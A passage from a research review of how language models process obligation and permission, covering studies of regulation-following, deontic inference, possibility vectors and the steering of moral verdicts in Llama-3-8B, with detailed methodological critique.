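| expects | 100 / 100 | 96 / 75 | 100 / 92 | 96 / 12 |
| recommends | 100 / 100 | 78 / 64 | 8 / 24 | 46 / 0 |
| encourages | 100 / 100 | 78 / 71 | 0 / 4 | 40 / 8 |

Each figure comes from at most 25 runs, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way and the difference between 92 and 100 means little. GPT-OSS and Grok differ by far more than that. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, complied every time under every verb, including at the two higher fines. Grok almost always complied for every verb down to "expects", but almost never under "recommends" unless the fine was substantial.

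Grok's sensitivity to the verb looks more like comprehension than keyword bias, because a regulation that recommends something does not require it. Grok complied less often under "recommends" (8%) than when the instructions said only that a regulation existed (60%), presumably because a recommendation implies that the buyer is free to decline. "Should use" had nearly the same effect as "requires", although linguists rank "should" as weaker than "must". Grok could still represent the strength of an obligation by degrees. The choice of supplier is all or nothing, so a graded quantity could produce a sudden drop in compliance once it fell below some threshold.

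Both the fine and the verb affected Gemini's compliance, although Okamoto and colleagues attribute its failures to the fine alone. Gemini complied 100% of the time when the rule used "requires" and mentioned no fine. Adding a sentence about a small fine cut compliance to 34%, and changing "requires" to "recommends" without a fine cut it to 46%. The drop under "requires" makes it harder to infer normative force from the modal word, because the rule was just as mandatory with the fine as without it.

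Permission affected GPT-OSS much more than any change of verb did. In another version, the instructions said that following the regulation was not mandatory and that the company could still use any vendor. With no fine, compliance fell from 100% under "requires" to 0% for both GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 Flash, while Llama 4 Maverick still complied about half the time. This is the closest the study comes to comparing "must" with "may".

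### Treating permission as the opposite of obligation

Ozeki and colleagues used 60 problems to test whether five models from 2024 accept the inference from obligation to permission, which is valid in standard deontic logic. They gave the models no worked examples and set the randomness of the output to zero. GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B each accepted the inference in 38% of the problems, GPT-4o in 57%, Phi-4 in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 82%.

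All the models except Llama 3.1 8B rejected the reverse inference, from permission to obligation, every time, so failure on this scale doesn't mean that they confused the two concepts. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent, because it accepted every case of the contrapositive, that if something is not permitted then it is not obligatory, but rejected the logically equivalent inference from obligation to permission 43% of the time.

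The wording of the permission explains some of GPT-4o's failures. Besides "permitted" and "allowed", Ozeki and colleagues used the phrase "can choose to". When told that someone must look after their health, GPT-4o rejected the conclusion that the person can choose to do so, on the grounds that this phrase makes the matter optional. Most people would probably agree that it does. If the five phrasings of permission came up equally often, "can choose to" would appear in a fifth of the problems, too few to explain all of GPT-4o's failures. But "may" and "allowed" also suggest free choice, though less strongly.

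Inferences about certainty have the same logical form as those about obligation, but most of the models did better on them. GPT-4o accepted the step from "certain" to "possible" in 92% of cases. Llama 3.1 8B was the exception, accepting it in only 40%, close to its score on obligation. Such a large gap between certainty and obligation in most models would be surprising if they handled both through one general contrast between all and some, although differences in everyday usage might produce it.

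Accuracy also depended on what the sentences were about. Across all the single-premise problems about norms, GPT-4o scored 94% when the content agreed with common sense, 87% with made-up words and 72% when the content contradicted common sense, as in a statement that parents have no obligation to care for their children. The paper describes Phi-4 as an exception that did best on content contradicting common sense. But the paper's detailed results give Phi-4 88% for content that agrees with common sense and 76% for content that contradicts it, so the two figures appear to be swapped in the summary table.

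All five models did worst with made-up words when inferring permission from obligation. GPT-4o-mini got 10% right and GPT-4o 45%. There were only 20 problems of each type, but the pattern makes sense. When a sentence is about an invented activity, the model has little to go on except the modal words, and it tends to treat them as mutually exclusive. This is further reason to expect a direction from "may" to "must" to contrast optional with compulsory.

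### How often models write these words

Models also use words of obligation less often than people do. *The Deontic Gap*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, counted "must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "have to", "has to" and "had to" in text written by models and by people. The table gives occurrences per 10,000 words.

| Type of text | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives from news articles | 9.9 | 13.5 |
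| Answers to questions | 21.8 | 29.2 |
| Short fiction | 7.6 | 25.7 |
| School essays | 25.3 | 52.9 |

ChatGPT wrote the answers, and GPT-4o wrote everything else. Given the same fiction prompts as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a newer model from a different company, used these words 9.7 times per 10,000 words, so the shortage is not limited to OpenAI's models.

In the news narratives and answers, models used fewer words of obligation than people overall, but they used "must" more often, at 3.4 times per 10,000 words against 2.5. Most of the shortfall came from "have to" (1.7 against 5.3) and "should" (4.6 against 6.1). According to the preprint, this is because models lean towards the formal style of their training data, but the history of individual words in published books only partly supports this explanation.

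These counts measure word forms rather than meanings, a limitation stated in the preprint. They include epistemic uses of "must" and miss plain commands such as "Sign in at the desk". A model could write fewer modal words and still give just as many orders. The same problem would affect a steering experiment that counted "must" in the output. The type of text would also matter, since GPT-4o used words of obligation more than three times as often in essays as in fiction. Such an experiment would at least need to compare steered and unsteered text from the same prompts.

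### Separating the duty from the reaction

A direction extracted from modal words may capture a learned reaction to the word, present even where there is no obligation. The sentences from Park and colleagues could be used to test this, though their study did not do so. People gave similar ratings to role sentences without "must" (3.11) and everyday sentences with it (3.33), so a direction that tracks obligation as people see it should give the two groups similar projections. Llama 3.1 70B would be a good model to test because its activations are open to inspection and it answered yes to 6% of the role sentences without a modal word but 86% of the everyday sentences with one. If the direction separated the groups as sharply as those answers did, it would be tracking the model's reaction to the word.

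Steering with that direction could still change which sentences the model calls obligatory, because its answers depend on the same reaction. A change in the answers would therefore not answer the question.

A researcher could also build the direction without modal words, from role sentences and everyday sentences in their original form. Llama 3.1 8B labelled 98% of the role sentences deontic and none of the everyday ones, so it must have some way of telling them apart. It might be detecting duty, but it might also be using the line of context that only the role sentences have. The researcher would therefore have to give both groups the same format first.

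## Directions that separate possible from impossible events

Researchers have already built directions for another kind of modality, using sentences without modal words such as "can" or "possibly". In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Michael Lepori of Brown University and five colleagues looked for directions that separate events by how possible they are. "Someone chilled a drink using ice" describes an everyday event, and "Someone chilled a drink using fire" describes an impossible one. Only the last word differs, so the model has to tell the events apart using what it has learned about ice and fire.

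### Four categories of event

The sentences come from *Shades of Zero* by Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), a study of how people tell the impossible from the nonsensical. It has 70 openings, each with four endings, one per category.

| Category | Definition | Ending for "Someone chilled a drink using" |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | Possible and commonplace | ice |
| Improbable | Possible but unusual | snow |
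| Impossible | Breaks a law of nature | fire |
| Inconceivable | Makes no sense in any possible world | yesterday |

Hu and colleagues asked 149 people to sort the events as probable, improbable, impossible or "nonsense", the label for inconceivable events. Their answers matched the intended category for 96% of probable events and 83% of inconceivable ones, but only 63% of impossible and 55% of improbable ones. Most mismatches were between neighbouring categories. For example, people called improbable events probable 36% of the time.

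Another 50 people rated the likelihood of each event from 0 to 100. Probable events averaged 92, improbable ones 46, impossible ones 5 and inconceivable ones 4. The last two averages are statistically indistinguishable, so people who separate impossible events from inconceivable ones must be using something other than perceived likelihood.

### Building and testing the vectors

Lepori's team used contrastive activation addition, the averaging of paired differences described earlier for "must" and "may". They read the activations at the final full stop, which both sentences in a pair share.

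The four categories form six pairs, and each pair has its own direction, called a modal difference vector. The probable–impossible vector, for example, points from impossible events towards probable ones. To choose a layer, the researchers built the vector from four fifths of the items and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had been used for testing. They then rebuilt the vector from all the items at the best layer.

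To classify a new pair, they projected both sentences onto the vector and labelled the one with the larger projection as more plausible. Random guessing would be right half the time. This task is easier than judging a sentence on its own, because every pair contains one sentence of each kind.

The new pairs came from three other data sets, whose sentences break the rules of the world in different ways. One includes biological impossibilities, such as a person about to be born with wings. The other two include sentences like "The laptop bought the teacher", which the team counts as inconceivable because laptops can't buy things. In the original items, an inconceivable ending is always abstract, such as "yesterday" or "a sigh". A vector that only distinguished abstract from concrete nouns would not help identify the laptop sentence as inconceivable.

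The team tested eleven models, from the smallest GPT-2 to OLMo-2 13B, and compared the vectors with three alternatives: the probability that the model gives to each sentence, principal components of the activations for Wikipedia text, and random directions.

In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability on every comparison, and they beat the other two alternatives. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't list them. A Brown University press release, *Do AI language models ‘understand’ the real world?* (2026), gives an accuracy of roughly 85% for categories as close as improbable and impossible. None of the new data sets pairs impossible events with inconceivable ones, so the team could not test how well the vector for that distinction works on new data.

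The six smaller models did worse, and sentence probability separated probable from inconceivable sentences better than their vectors did. *Is This Just Fantasy?* takes this to mean that no single direction in these models reliably covers both kinds of inconceivable sentence, the kind with an abstract noun and the kind with a laptop that shops. Similarly, an obligation direction built from rules for visitors might miss the duty to keep a promise, even in a model that handles both well.

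### Can sentence probabilities show what a model knows?

Earlier researchers mostly judged models by the probabilities the models assign to whole sentences. A model that distinguishes possible from impossible events should assign a lower probability to "The laptop bought the teacher" than to "The teacher bought the laptop."

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models on pairs of sentences, one describing a possible event and the other an impossible one. The models gave the possible event the higher probability in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both events were possible but one was unlikely, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they gave the more likely event the higher probability in only 74% to 84% of pairs, while people's average ratings were higher for that event in 95%. The models' probabilities also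 depended on features such as sentence length and word frequency, which had no such effect on people's ratings.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made the test harder by pairing an impossible ending that fits the topic with a possible one that doesn't. In one pair, a car gets a parking ticket either "by the brake" or "by the explorer". All the models they tested gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. Pythia 6.9B gave the possible sentence the higher probability in 99% of pairs like "doctor" against "stamp" (as the discoverer of a cure), but in only 28% of pairs like "guest" against "medication". Larger models did no better on the hard pairs.

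*Shades of Zero*, by contrast, found that the average probability of the endings fell with each category, from probable through to inconceivable, in five models ranging from a small GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B. This held even after Hu and colleagues allowed for how common the endings were. A baseline that only counted word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text did not separate the four categories. These results are compatible with those of Michaelov and colleagues, because averages over sentences not designed to mislead can fall in the right order even when a model fails on pairs in which the topic favours the wrong answer.

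Lepori's team tested the vectors on misleading pairs of this kind. The vectors separated them reliably, while the probabilities were systematically wrong. So the activations contain information about what can happen that may not show in a sentence's probability, which also depends on topic, length and vocabulary. For the same reason, how likely a model is to write "Visitors must sign in" is a poor guide to whether it represents the rule.

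The result is less decisive than it may look, for two reasons. First, principal components also did well on the misleading pairs, although only the modal difference vectors also handled pairs that contain the same words in a different order. Second, the studies label events differently. Michaelov and colleagues call it impossible for a brake to issue a parking ticket, whereas Lepori's team classes such events as inconceivable, a category that models separate from the others early and easily. Only one data set provides evidence that the vectors carry over to new material when "impossible" has the narrower sense of breaking a law of nature.

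### The order in which the distinctions appear

The vectors become accurate in much the same order as model size, layer depth or training time increases. Models first separate inconceivable events from the rest. They then separate probable from impossible events, probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. Lepori's team compared stages of training using saved copies of one model, OLMo-2 7B.

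Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern in the sentence probabilities of an earlier OLMo model, where the split between improbable and impossible also came late. Young children have trouble with the same distinction and tend to say that merely unusual events can't happen. The early success with inconceivable sentences may simply reflect how rarely verbs such as "bought" occur with subjects like "laptop" in text.

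If normative force behaves like this, "must" and "must not" might separate at an earlier layer than "must" and "should". This is only a guess, but it is a reason to test every contrast at every layer instead of using the easiest pair to choose one layer for all of them.

### Comparing projections with people's judgements

People disagree about borderline cases, and Lepori's team tested whether the vectors reflect this disagreement. They gave each sentence three scores, its projections onto the probable–improbable, improbable–impossible and impossible–inconceivable vectors. They then used logistic regression to predict from these scores the share of people choosing each category. For each sentence, they fitted the regression to all the other sentences.

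The table shows some of their examples, with activations and probabilities from Gemma-2 9B. Here people only had to say whether an event was possible.

| Someone is about to... | People answering "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
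| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Predictions from sentence probability barely vary between events, while those from the vectors follow people's answers fairly closely, though they still rate staying awake for five years as more possible than people do. These examples are hand-picked, but the vectors also outperformed every alternative across the three data sets with human judgements. They more accurately predicted both the shares and which sentences people would disagree about.

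Sentence probability was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it provides only one number per sentence, while the vectors provide three. But the vectors also did better than three principal components or three random directions. Removing any one of the three vectors made predictions for the four-category data worse, so a single scale of plausibility would not have been enough.

The researchers also compared projections onto each vector with people's ratings of the same sentences to see what the vector might represent. Projections onto the probable–improbable vector correlated closely with how likely people thought the event was, and projections onto the impossible–inconceivable vector correlated with how easy the sentence was to picture. Projections onto the improbable–impossible vector correlated with several ratings, including likelihood, ease of picturing, making sense and grammaticality,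 so it is hard to say what that vector represents. A researcher could do the same for "must" and "may" by asking people to rate sentences for bindingness, politeness, formality and threat. If the projections followed formality as closely as bindingness, the researcher would need more evidence that the direction represents bindingness.

### A first attempt at steering

In most of the paper, Lepori's team only reads the vectors, but an appendix reports a preliminary steering test on Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 3B. The team wrote 30 new openings, such as "Someone measured the furniture using a", and pushed the activations at every token towards improbable, impossible or inconceivable events. Without steering, Gemma's continuations included "tape measure" and "ruler". Steering towards the impossible gave "telescope" and "microscope", and steering towards the inconceivable gave "team" and "word".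 Steering didn't always work, and Llama still had someone hitting a ball with a "bat" when steered towards the inconceivable.

They measured success by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the unsteered model gives to the new text. Surprisal rose in the expected order, from no steering to steering toward improbable, impossible and then inconceivable events. But anything that damages the text also raises surprisal, and one of Gemma's "inconceivable" continuations was a string of broken symbols. They compared the results only with the unsteered model, so it's unknown how much a random vector of the same size would have raised surprisal. If the vectors kept their original lengths, the one for inconceivable events could also have been the longest, and the same multiplier would then have changed the activations most. The vectors do affect what the models write, but the surprisal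 scores can't show that they do so by changing what the models treat as possible.

### What carries over to obligation

Word identity explains less here than it would with "must" and "may", because the endings differ from item to item and no single word appears in all the probable sentences and none of the impossible ones. In the examples about staying awake, "hours", "days" and "years" are all ordinary words, and whether the event can happen depends on the event as a whole. This is encouraging for obligation, because a model can evidently have a direction for a modal distinction that no modal word marks, and difference in means can find it from 70 items.

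Possible and impossible events correspond to permitted and forbidden acts, P p and ¬P p. A required act would correspond to an event that is bound to happen, but none of the four categories consists of such events. The results therefore make a direction from forbidden to permitted more plausible, but they provide little evidence about a direction from "may" to "must".

The recipe also relies on the laws of nature being the same in every sentence, so that changing "ice" to "fire" is enough to change the category. Obligation usually depends on a rule that the text has to state. Signing in, for example, is the same act whether a museum requires it or merely offers a visitors' book. Some acts are exceptions, such as stopping at a red light, which most people already know is compulsory. A direction built from those would measure general knowledge of duties and might not respond to a rule that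 the model has only just read.

A researcher could avoid this by stating the rule in an opening sentence and ending both texts with the same words, such as "A visitor signs in." The researcher would then read the activations at the last full stop, as Lepori's team did. The opening sentences would still differ in wording, so the controls for wording would still be needed.

The probable–improbable vector could also help to check a direction built from "must" and "may". People generally do what they have to do more often than what they are free to do, so signing in is more likely under "Visitors must sign in" than under "Visitors may sign in". A direction built from such pairs might therefore partly measure likelihood. The researcher could build both directions in the same model, at the same layer and token, and calculate their cosine similarity. If it is well above zero, the researcher could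 subtract from the "must" direction its component along the probable–improbable vector and test whether the remainder still separates held-out pairs.

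## Steering moral verdicts between permissive and restrictive in Llama-3-8B

Lepori's team mostly read their vectors and had only begun to steer with them. Liga and Yu (2025) made steering the main experiment in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, a short, peer-reviewed paper that presents pilot results. They steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chatbot model Meta released in 2024, towards calling an act acceptable or calling it wrong. This appears to be the closest anyone has come to steering a model between obligation and permission.

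### Sentences that stop before the verdict

Each prompt is an unfinished sentence. Liga and Yu paired "Lying to save lives is morally..." with "Lying to save face is morally...", which calls for a harsher word. Other pairs contrast "Helping others" with "Harming others", or stealing to save lives with stealing for personal gain. Words such as "acceptable" and "justified" count as permissive, and "wrong" and "unacceptable" as restrictive.

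The paper's abstract also mentions replacing "wrong" with "acceptable" in the prompt, but all four pairs listed in the paper change the act or its purpose. Liga and Yu liken such edits to small differences of fact that can reverse a court's decision. The moral rules stay the same within each pair, unlike in a pair of "must" and "may" sentences, where only the rule changes. The difference in activations could therefore reflect anything that distinguishes saving lives from saving face, such as how much is at stake or how kind the act sounds. The verdicts also contrast permitted acts with forbidden ones (P p with F p), so no verdict corresponds to "must".

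Both sentences in each listed pair end in the same word, which is one clear strength of the prompts. The last token therefore can't produce a difference by itself, the way a final "must" or "may" would at the embedding layer.

The 284 pairs are far from independent. Liga and Yu expanded a smaller set of seed pairs by swapping "morally" for "ethically", inserting "generally", or starting with "In general" or "From an ethical standpoint". They don't report the number of seeds, but all combinations of these edits would give 12 versions of each, so two dozen seeds could produce the whole set. Percentages out of 284 are therefore probably less precise than the sample size suggests.

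To score a prompt, Liga and Yu took the model's score for the permissive words as the next token and subtracted its score for the restrictive words. This is the logit margin, m. The effect of steering is the change in the margin:

Δ = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

### A separate direction for every pair

After attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately and adds its output to the residual stream. Liga and Yu worked with the MLP's output at the last token, in ten of the model's 32 layers. They called the prompt to be steered the base and its partner the source, and computed

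v = (h(source) − h(base)) / ‖h(source) − h(base)‖

Each pair has its own direction in each layer, and that direction is tested on the same pair that produced it, so success would not show that the model has a shared direction for permissiveness. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) also steers a Llama model, but it uses vectors for whole moral foundations, which are broad kinds of moral concern such as care and fairness.

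While the model ran, Liga and Yu replaced the MLP's output in all ten layers with

h' = h + α s σ v / √10

Here σ is the standard deviation of the entries of h, which adjusts the push to the scale of each layer. Dividing by √10 keeps the total push from growing with the number of layers. This model's vectors have 4,096 entries, so if the entries average about zero, the length of h is about √4096 = 64 times σ. At α = 1.2, the largest strength in the experiment, the push is then only about 0.6% of the length of the MLP's output.

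A sign probe sets the factor s to +1 or −1. For each pair and layer, Liga and Yu tried a push of strength 0.8 and checked the margin. If the margin moved towards the restrictive words, they reversed the direction, so that a positive α should always favour the permissive words.

Checking the sign is reasonable, because *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction that correctly detects a concept can suppress it when added to the activations. But this probe uses the same margin, on the same pair, as the final score. A random direction would also pass it, after being reversed in about half of cases. The paper doesn't report how often the probe reversed a direction that already ran from the harsher prompt to the milder one, which would have been useful to know.

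### A threshold taken from neutral prompts

Almost any steering moves the margin between permissive and restrictive words a little, so Liga and Yu needed a threshold for how large a shift should count. To set it, they steered prompts with no moral content, such as "The weather today is..." and "The capital of France is...", at strengths of ±0.8 and ±1.0, and measured how far the margin moved. In absolute value, 95% of these shifts were no larger than 0.078, which they used as the threshold τ.

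Liga and Yu counted a moral pair as a success only if its margin moved by more than τ in the expected direction. They determined the expected direction by letting the model complete the source prompt and classifying the completion as permissive or restrictive, using either a small language model or a word list.

This safeguard is useful, and a study of "must" and "may" could adopt it by checking how much steering shifts the model between "compulsory" and "optional" after a sentence about the weather. The threshold is still low in absolute terms. For two single words, a shift of 0.078 multiplies the odds of one against the other by about 1.08 (e^0.078), which would move a model evenly split between "acceptable" and "wrong" to 52% against 48%.

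### Results for whole layers

| Steering strength α | Pairs past the threshold | Share of 284 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 2 | 0.7% |
| −1.0 | 3 | 1.1% |
| −0.8 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 2.1% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 3.5% |
| 1.2 | 57 | 20.1% |

The paper's main figure is 20.1%, at α = 1.2. However, Liga and Yu set the threshold using neutral prompts steered less strongly, and stronger steering should shift those prompts further too. If shifts grow in proportion to α, neutral prompts steered at 1.2 would have given a threshold between 0.094 and 0.117. On the same assumption, a pair passes 0.094 at α = 1.2 exactly when it passes 0.078 at α = 1.0, and only 10 pairs did that.

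Strength 1.0 is the fairer test because it was among the strengths used to set the threshold τ. Only 3.5% of moral pairs passed at that strength, while τ was set so that about 5% of neutral readings would exceed it. The comparison is rough because the neutral figure includes shifts in both directions and some from weaker steering. Still, there is little sign that steering moved the verdict on lying more than it moved the same words after "The weather today is".

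The jump from 10 pairs to 57 is odd. If shifts were proportional to α, 47 pairs would have to have moved by 0.065 to 0.078 at α = 1.0, just short of the threshold. Rounding may have contributed. One of the two computing set-ups used 16-bit number formats, including bfloat16, in which numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so a token's score in that range can't change by only 0.078. The default format was more precise, but the paper doesn't specify which set-up produced the reported results.

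Steering with negative strengths almost never succeeded. Pushing towards the restrictive words may have failed, or the scoring may have treated permissive shifts as the expected result even when α was negative. The paper's two descriptions of the expected direction differ on this point. Either way, the whole-layer results are not good evidence that the method can make a verdict stricter.

### The number 278

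Before steering, the model preferred a permissive word for 253 of the 284 pairs, so steering could make only 31 more verdicts permissive.

Liga and Yu report that 278 pairs shifted towards permissive and 6 towards restrictive at α = 1.2. In the same sentence, they give 278 as the new count of permissive verdicts, up from 253. These quantities differ because a pair can shift towards permissive and still have a restrictive verdict, as when its margin moves from −2.0 to −1.9.

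The paper's list of measures defines the count as the number of shifts. If that is what 278 means, the paper has no figure for verdicts after steering, and the rise from 253 to 278 compares a number of verdicts with a number of shifts. The sign probe had set every layer to push towards permissive, so 278 shifts in that direction are not surprising.

If 278 is instead the number of permissive verdicts, then at least 25 of the 31 restrictive ones changed. That is possible only if most of the restrictive prompts were close calls or among the few pairs with larger shifts.

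### Unchanged answers about the weather

Liga and Yu also tested whether steering affects unrelated text. They ran three neutral prompts for each of the 284 pairs, with and without steering, and the short completions matched in all 852 cases, ignoring capital letters and symbols.

The steering code may not have been active in this test. Liga and Yu steered with hooks, which are pieces of code that alter activations while a model runs. They describe a mask that disables the hooks on neutral prompts unless a particular position is active. If the mask disabled the hooks here, the completions had to match. The hooks must have worked when Liga and Yu set the threshold, because the neutral margins moved, but the two tests may have used different settings.

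Even with working hooks, the text would probably not have changed. The model always wrote its highest-scoring token, and a change of less than 0.1 in a score is unlikely to displace "Paris" as the top token for the capital of France. The paper doesn't report how often the same push changed the completions of moral prompts, which would be the natural comparison.

### Five neurons per layer

In a second experiment, Liga and Yu steered only a few neurons in each of two late layers, numbers 28 and 31. In their formulas, a neuron is one entry of the MLP's output. Other researchers often use the word for a unit inside the MLP, as *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) does in steering a chatbot between guarded and eager replies. (The implementation notes add some doubt, because they describe hooks that run before a module, which would normally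 change its input.)

For each pair and layer, Liga and Yu chose the neurons whose values differed most between the two prompts. They moved each one up or down by ασ, with α = 1.2, after a separate sign probe for every neuron. With five neurons per layer, 100% of pairs "flipped" under +α and 100% reversed under −α. Ten neurons gave the same result. With one neuron per layer, 89.1% flipped and 88.7% reversed. (89.1% is 253 pairs, which is also the number that were permissive before steering. This may be a coincidence.)

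A "flip" here means that the margin moved by more than 0.039, half the earlier threshold, whether or not the verdict changed. For a model evenly split between two words, a shift of 0.039 moves the probability of one word from 50% to 51%. Most pairs were already permissive, so a push towards permissive couldn't have changed their verdicts.

The sign probes also make the result much less surprising. Let gⱼ be the change in the margin when neuron j alone moves up by one nudge. If gⱼ is negative, the probe reverses the nudge, so the neuron contributes |gⱼ| either way. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) treats a model's scores as approximately linear in the direction added. On that approximation the separate effects add up, and for five neurons in each of two layers,

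Δ ≈ |g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₁₀|

Every term is zero or positive. Under −α, the total is the same size with a minus sign.

If moving one neuron up raises the margin by 0.03 and moving another up lowers it by 0.02, the probe reverses the second nudge, and together they raise the margin by 0.05, which counts as a flip. With −α, the margin falls by 0.05, which counts as a reversal. This can happen even if neither neuron has anything to do with morality. Ten neurons picked at random would also push the margin in the chosen direction, and could differ from the selected neurons only in how far they moved it. Liga and Yu report whether each shift passed 0.039 but not its size.

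Layer 31 is the model's last layer. After it, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into scores for the next token. Steering there makes "acceptable" more likely relative to "wrong" almost directly, since no later layer can process the case differently.

Liga and Yu suggest that the gap between 20.1% for whole layers and 100% for neurons arises because the neuron edits concentrate the effect and avoid cancellation between layers. There are simpler explanations. In the neuron experiment, they used half the threshold, chose a sign for each neuron separately, and made larger edits. Shifting five neurons by ασ each adds a vector of length √5 ασ, while the whole-layer edit adds one of length ασ/√10. As the formulas are written, the neuron edit in each layer is √50, or about seven, times as long.

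### Missing comparisons and later work

Liga and Yu chose α = 1.2 because it gave the best result on the pairs they then reported, and they concede that this "can inflate apparent success". They also acknowledge that they used one model and few neutral prompts, and that their measure covers only the next token. They list random and shuffled directions among the next steps. Their limitations section doesn't discuss the circularity of the sign probes or the weak definition of a flip.

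The most important omission is a comparison with random directions, which can have sizeable effects. When Shi steered a different model, two random directions moved a similar margin by 0.64 and 0.78 on average, compared with 1.72 for the learned direction. Without a random-direction test, we can't attribute Liga and Yu's 57 successes to the contrast between their prompts.

*Echoes of Deeds* (2026) used a stricter comparison, between directions from morally relevant histories and directions from favourable but morally irrelevant ones. The moral directions had the larger effect on the log odds of the model's choices in 15 of 16 comparisons, across eight models and both signs of steering. This is better evidence that a direction carries moral content, because favourable content alone would have affected both kinds of direction. The study also tested its directions on 200 items from an independent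 source, and in four models the moral direction still had the larger effect under both signs.

*From Heads to Neurons* (2026) shows that the missing controls are practical for neurons. In models that process both images and text, it tuned the strength of each neuron's adjustment on 20% of a new data set and tested on the other 80%. The chosen neurons consistently did better than random ones. The tasks included reading text in images and writing captions, so the result is not evidence about moral verdicts.

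*Where Paths Split* (Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci, 2026) also pursues localised, calibrated control of moral reasoning, but it is a separate project. Liga and Yu planned to test models of other sizes and families, and to compare chatbots with models that have had no instruction training. No such follow-up appears to have been published, and the University of Luxembourg's record of their paper lists no citations.

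### Adapting the method to "must" and "may"

A researcher could keep the neutral threshold and change most of the rest of the experiment. The prompts could be "Visitors must sign in. Signing in is..." and the same text with "may" in place of "must", scored by comparing the model's preference for "compulsory" and "optional". Unlike Liga and Yu's pairs, these change the rule but keep the act the same. Before steering, the model should prefer "compulsory" for about half of the prompts, so that steering can change verdicts in both directions.

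The researcher would average the differences over a training set, subtracting "may" from "must" to fix the sign. They would choose the strength on a second set of pairs and measure the result on a third, keeping all versions of a seed in the same set. They would also run neutral prompts and random directions through the same steps at every strength. Fixing the sign of each random direction on the training pairs would give it the same advantage as the real one, so the choice of sign would be a less likely explanation for any remaining difference on the third set.

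## Directions for moral reasons framed as rules or as consequences

Liga and Yu steered a model's verdict on an act, but people can give different reasons for the same verdict. A museum might require visitors to sign in because its policy says so or because firefighters need to know who is inside. Permissions can also rest on either kind of reason.

| | Reason from a rule | Reason from consequences |
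|---|---|---|
| Required | Visitors must sign in, because museum policy demands it. | Visitors must sign in, because firefighters need to know who is inside. |
| Permitted | Visitors may sign in, because museum policy allows it. | Visitors may sign in, because it disturbs nobody. |

A direction for normative force should separate the rows of this table. Several research groups have instead looked for directions that separate the columns or whole ethical theories. Their results are easy to mistake for evidence about obligation, because duty-based ethics and obligation are described in many of the same words.

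### Varying the framing and the verdict independently

Shi took scenarios from three existing collections of moral cases and asked the model whether an action was acceptable. Rule-framed questions open with a norm, such as being careful around unfamiliar animals. Consequence-framed questions include an instruction to consider the outcomes for those involved. Within each framing, the correct answer is "acceptable" for half the questions and "unacceptable" for the other half, which gives four combinations of framing and answer, each with 180 training questions.

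Shi trained two linear classifiers on the last-token activations at each layer, one to tell rule-framed from consequence-framed questions and the other to tell the two verdicts apart. Shi then scaled each classifier's weights to length one to get two directions, Dir-A for framing and Dir-B for the verdict. At layer 10 of Qwen2.5-7B, a chatbot model from Alibaba, projections onto Dir-A had a correlation of 0.90 with the framing and 0.03 with the verdict. Projections onto Dir-B had a correlation of 0.86 with the verdict and 0.02 with the framing. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave similar results.

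These numbers rule out a single scale of strictness. Framing and verdict are uncorrelated in the data, so the squared correlations of any one score with the two labels can't add up to more than 1, and the squared correlations here add up to about 1.55. But the numbers don't show what Dir-A represents, because a simple count of the word "rule" would also correlate with the framing and not with the verdict.

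Dir-B's classifier identified the correct verdict for all 240 test questions, while Qwen answered only 61% of them correctly. Qwen may not use all the information in its activations when it answers, but a perfect score on moral questions more likely means that something in the wording reveals the answer. Shi also concedes that the source of a scenario partly predicts its framing. This contradicts the paper's description of the data set, in which every scenario appears with both questions.

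Neither direction contrasts obligation with option. Dir-B separates permitted acts from forbidden ones, and no question asks whether an action is required.

### Steering along Dir-A

Shi added Dir-A to the last token's activation in Qwen and measured the change in the log odds of "acceptable" or "yes" against "unacceptable" or "no". The strength was 60, about 14% of the average length of an activation at layer 10.

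| Framing | Correct verdict | α | Mean shift | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 | 1.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 | 1.66 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 | −0.40 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 | −1.14 |

Cohen's d is the mean shift divided by the standard deviation of the shifts, so a value above 1 means the effect is large compared with its variation between questions. Three of the four rows have a d above 1. A shift of 2.03 multiplies the odds of "acceptable" by about 7.6. Random directions moved the margin less than half as far as Dir-A did.

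Because the rule-framed rows use a positive α and the others a negative one, the table can't show whether the two kinds of question respond differently to the same α. In a second table in the paper, which uses an α of +60 throughout, the shift at the same layer for rule-framed questions with the answer "acceptable" is −1.08 instead of +2.03. The paper doesn't explain the reversal. It is therefore fairly clear that Dir-A affects verdicts, but not in which direction.

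Steering raised Qwen's accuracy from 61.3% to 65.0%, a net gain of nine questions out of 240. Eight of the nine came from consequence-framed questions with the answer "acceptable". Qwen had answered 18% of these correctly before steering, so almost any push towards "acceptable" would have helped.

### When the rule and the outcome conflict

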